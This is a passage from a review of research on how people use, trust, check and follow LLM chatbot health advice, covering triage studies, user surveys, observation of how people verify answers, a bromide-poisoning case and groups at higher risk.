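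When a question leaves out important details, the LLM has to ask for them, as a doctor would, because tables and bold headings can't fix an answer based on incomplete information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that developers should test this skill directly. Users' wording also mattered. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

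An LLM named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. So participants reported no relevant condition in at least half of the conversations where the LLM had named one.

This loss is the one that presentation could plausibly reduce. The LLMs suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. They were therefore barely better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen among them at random. (They could also add conditions of their own, so this is only a rough measure of sensitivity to accuracy.)

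An answer might help more if it put the most urgent possibility first, identified which symptom would distinguish it from the others, and ended with one clear recommendation about care. The tool in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) has a related feature, a summary sheet beside the chat that updates as the patient talks. But Bean and colleagues kept the same interface throughout, so their study gives a reason to test such designs but doesn't show that they work. Making recommendations clearer would also make wrong ones easier to follow.

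Companies can't safely run those tests with simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues had LLMs play the participants, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the humans did. How well simulated patients did on a scenario also bore no relation to how well people did on it. LLMs don't skim, so a layout that works for them may not help a worried person reading on a phone.

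### Would newer chatbots do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three LLMs are now several generations old. Today's models are better at medicine and probably better at asking questions. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with current models and real users, so we can only guess how much of the gap remains. The old LLMs already scored about 95% on naming conditions when they had the full facts. More medical knowledge could hardly have helped there, so any large gain would have to come from the conversation.

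Tests of newer systems have mostly not included human participants. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, though it handled classic ones such as strokes correctly. When a friend or relative in a borderline case played down the symptoms, the tool's advice often changed, usually towards less urgent care.

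Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that the test forced the tool to pick A, B, C or D and stopped it from asking questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. The objection is fair, and it makes the 52% a poor estimate for ordinary use. But it doesn't show that ordinary use is safer, and in Bean's study the problems arose during free conversation.

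### How many people follow or check the advice?

Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people from several countries in May 2024. They asked which online sources people had used for health information in the past year, and whether they had cross-checked or followed what they found.

| Source | Users | Cross-checked it | Followed it |
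|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49% | 63% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31% | 65% |
| Social media | 119 | 36% | 50% |
| Health forums | 84 | 23% | 58% |
| **LLM chatbots** | **63** | **19%** | **48%** |
| Health apps | 54 | 11% | 59% |

Only 12 of the 63 chatbot users had cross-checked the information, and 30 had followed it. With so few people, the true figures could be from about 11% to 30% for checking and 36% to 60% for following. The small difference in checking between chatbot users and forum users could be due to chance. The difference between chatbot users and search engine users is too large to be due to chance, but people who use a search engine usually see several pages and may count that as checking.

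Fewer chatbot users followed the advice, which Yun and Bickmore interpret as greater caution. That interpretation is generous, because these users also rarely checked the advice. Thirty people followed it and only 12 reported checking any, so at least 18 followed it without reporting a check. Some of those who followed no advice may have asked for an explanation of a test result, which would have given them no advice to follow.

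People gave every source in the table the same median trustworthiness score, 4 out of 5, but their behaviour differed a good deal. Measuring trust alone would have missed the difference in how people treat chatbots and search engines.

In the KFF poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health in the past year later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health. Some people had used AI to prepare for an appointment, so following up wasn't always a way to check what the AI had told them.

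### Does mental effort discourage checking?

In *Modeling Behavioral Determinants of Following and Verifying AI-Generated Health Advice*, Alhur and Alnasser (2026) surveyed 487 Saudi adults who had used AI for health. They asked how demanding people found AI health information and whether they intended to verify it or just follow it. People who reported one standard deviation more cognitive load scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on intention to verify and 0.29 higher on intention to follow.

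People with higher *eHealth literacy*, the ability to find, judge and use health information online, had stronger intentions to verify (0.36). So did people with more confidence in using technology (0.25), and this confidence also seemed to protect them from the effect of load. If the published coefficients are all on the same scale, the link between load and verifying was about −0.17 for people one standard deviation above average in confidence and −0.37 for people one standard deviation below.

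Alhur and Alnasser recommend simpler answers with bullet points and prompts to verify, but the survey didn't test these changes. It compared people who find AI advice hard with people who find it easy, so it doesn't show what happens when the same person gets an easier answer. The experiments on easy wording suggest that this person might feel surer and see less need to check. People who find AI advice hard may also know less medicine or be less interested in checking. The load questions covered the difficulty of the medical content as well as its presentation.

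The measurements are also weak because participants rated their own skills, effort and intentions in one sitting, so a general tendency to give high or low ratings could create correlations. Fewer than a third had looked for AI health information in the previous three months. The negative sign on the indirect effect of literacy on verifying (−0.09) is probably a mistake, because the paper describes a positive effect in which literacy lowers load and lower load encourages verifying.

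### How people check an AI's answer

For *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) observed 30 people aged 18 to 39 over video calls in the summer of 2023. Each participant used both Google and Bing-Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, to advise a friend about an expensive juice detox, and then to answer a question they chose themselves, such as whether children should take Ritalin.

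With Google, all 30 participants opened at least three sources, and 23 went to official ones, such as a health ministry, even when these weren't at the top of the results. With Bing-Chat, half the participants clicked on its links, mostly to check whether it had summarized the pages faithfully. Twelve said they judged the chatbot by the kind of sources it cited. None asked it why it had chosen those sources or whether scientists agreed.

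Google's results page encouraged people to compare sources with each other, while a chatbot's answer with links encouraged them to compare the answer with its own links. This is some of the best evidence that format changes how people check information, although the two tools differed in much more than format. Checking an answer against its links is worthwhile because chatbots often cite pages that don't support their claims, but it can't show whether the chatbot picked a bad page or left out the best one.

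Sixteen of the 30 people also steered both tools towards what they already believed. One woman, shocked that an official website recommended Ritalin for children as young as four, asked Bing-Chat about the drug's side effects. Even an accurate answer to such a question can leave the reader with a one-sided picture.

The participants knew that researchers were watching them, so they probably checked more than they would at home. In Ding's experiment, people hovered over a citation in only about one answer in ten. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues also studied how people judged the information but did not score whether their final advice was right.

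### What a single poisoning can show

In 2025 Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues described a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and doctors diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago but is now rare.

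The case shows that someone can act on a chatbot's suggestion for months with serious results, but not that presentation influenced him. The doctors never saw his conversation, so nobody knows whether ChatGPT's answer had headings or a warning, or even whether it was about food, since bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products. Nobody can know what he would have done if he had read the same suggestion in plain text.

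Case reports also can't show how often such harm occurs. Doctors publish the unusual cases, and they have little reason to write up a patient whom a chatbot sent to hospital in time. Audits of chatbots do count wrong answers, but they don't measure whether anyone acted on them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* makes this point about a test by Zada and colleagues, in which experts and laypeople both judged only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers correct. The test showed that the answers could mislead people, but not that they had harmed anyone.

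### Trusting more and discriminating less

Some readers may be more at risk because they trust chatbots more, and others because they are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose Anna accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, while Ben accepts 60% and 50%. Anna trusts the chatbot more, but she is also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since her two rates differ by 40 points and Ben's by only 10. Both accept half of the wrong answers, but a general warning could make Anna reject a lot of good advice, while Ben mainly needs a way to check answers.

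Surveys can't find people like Ben, and few experiments that used both correct and incorrect answers have been large enough to compare groups. The most direct evidence comes from Ahmed's study, where the gap in trust between correct and incorrect hospital instructions was smaller among participants who depended heavily on AI.

**Education.** Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of US college graduates use chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people who didn't go beyond high school. A second poll from KFF (2026), in May, found that about three in ten adults at every level of education do so at least monthly, so the difference may lie mostly in occasional use. Graduates in that poll were also more confident that they could tell true AI health information from false, but it isn't clear that they can. The participants in Villavicencio's experiment all had degrees, yet they accepted more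 than half of the wrong medical answers.

Confidence seems to increase with use. In the May poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly felt able to tell true information from false, compared with 51% of those who used it less often or never. In an earlier KFF poll, 56% of adults were *not* confident that they could tell true from false chatbot information. By May 2026, 56% were confident, though the newer question was specifically about health. People may have learned to spot errors or just got used to chatbots. Neither poll tested whether they could actually tell true information from false.

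Yun and Bickmore found that people with higher eHealth literacy were slightly more likely to check online health information and to follow it (correlations of 0.12 and 0.14). The literacy scale asks people to rate their own skills, so it may partly measure confidence rather than skill. The correlations cover all online sources together.

People with low health literacy may get worse answers from AI to begin with. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, an AI decision aid's first choice of medical concept was right 47.6% of the time for simulated patients with limited health literacy and 81.9% for those with proficient health literacy. Real patients may not resemble the simulated ones, as Bean's study showed, but the direction of the difference is believable. Someone who describes symptoms vaguely may get a worse answer in the same neat format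 and be less able to notice that it is worse.

**AI literacy.** In their study of risk cards, Zhou and colleagues tested people's knowledge of LLMs instead of asking them to rate it, and found that those who knew least trusted LLMs most. That result doesn't show who is better at spotting a wrong dose. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, people with a more favourable attitude to AI, which is different from understanding it, followed online health advice slightly more and checked it slightly less.

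**Age.** Young adults use chatbots for health more than older people do, are more confident of judging what they read, and are less likely to see a doctor afterwards. KFF's March figures imply that about 58% of users aged 18 to 29 did not follow up on a physical health question, compared with 42% of users of all ages. It is unknown whether young people or people over 65 are worse at spotting errors, and researchers have studied the older group even less. Only 17% of people over 65 used chatbots for health in Kikuchi's survey, but they are more likely to take several medicines, so a wrong answer about a drug interaction could do them more harm.

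**Illness.** In Yun and Bickmore's survey, people with a chronic condition consulted more types of source than other people did, but they were no more likely to use chatbots and did not follow or check information noticeably more or less often. People who have had a disease for years may know a lot about it, which could help them catch errors about that disease but few errors on other subjects. Acute illness is harder to study. Bean's participants were calm and imagining a headache, while someone in real pain might read every line or stop at the first reassuring line.

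**Access to care.** Among AI users under 30 in KFF's survey, 38% said a major reason they used AI for health information was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% said they couldn't afford to see a provider. A doctor can correct a wrong answer that a patient believed at the next appointment. People without a doctor may never get that correction, so even a small effect of formatting could do them more harm, however well they judge what they read.
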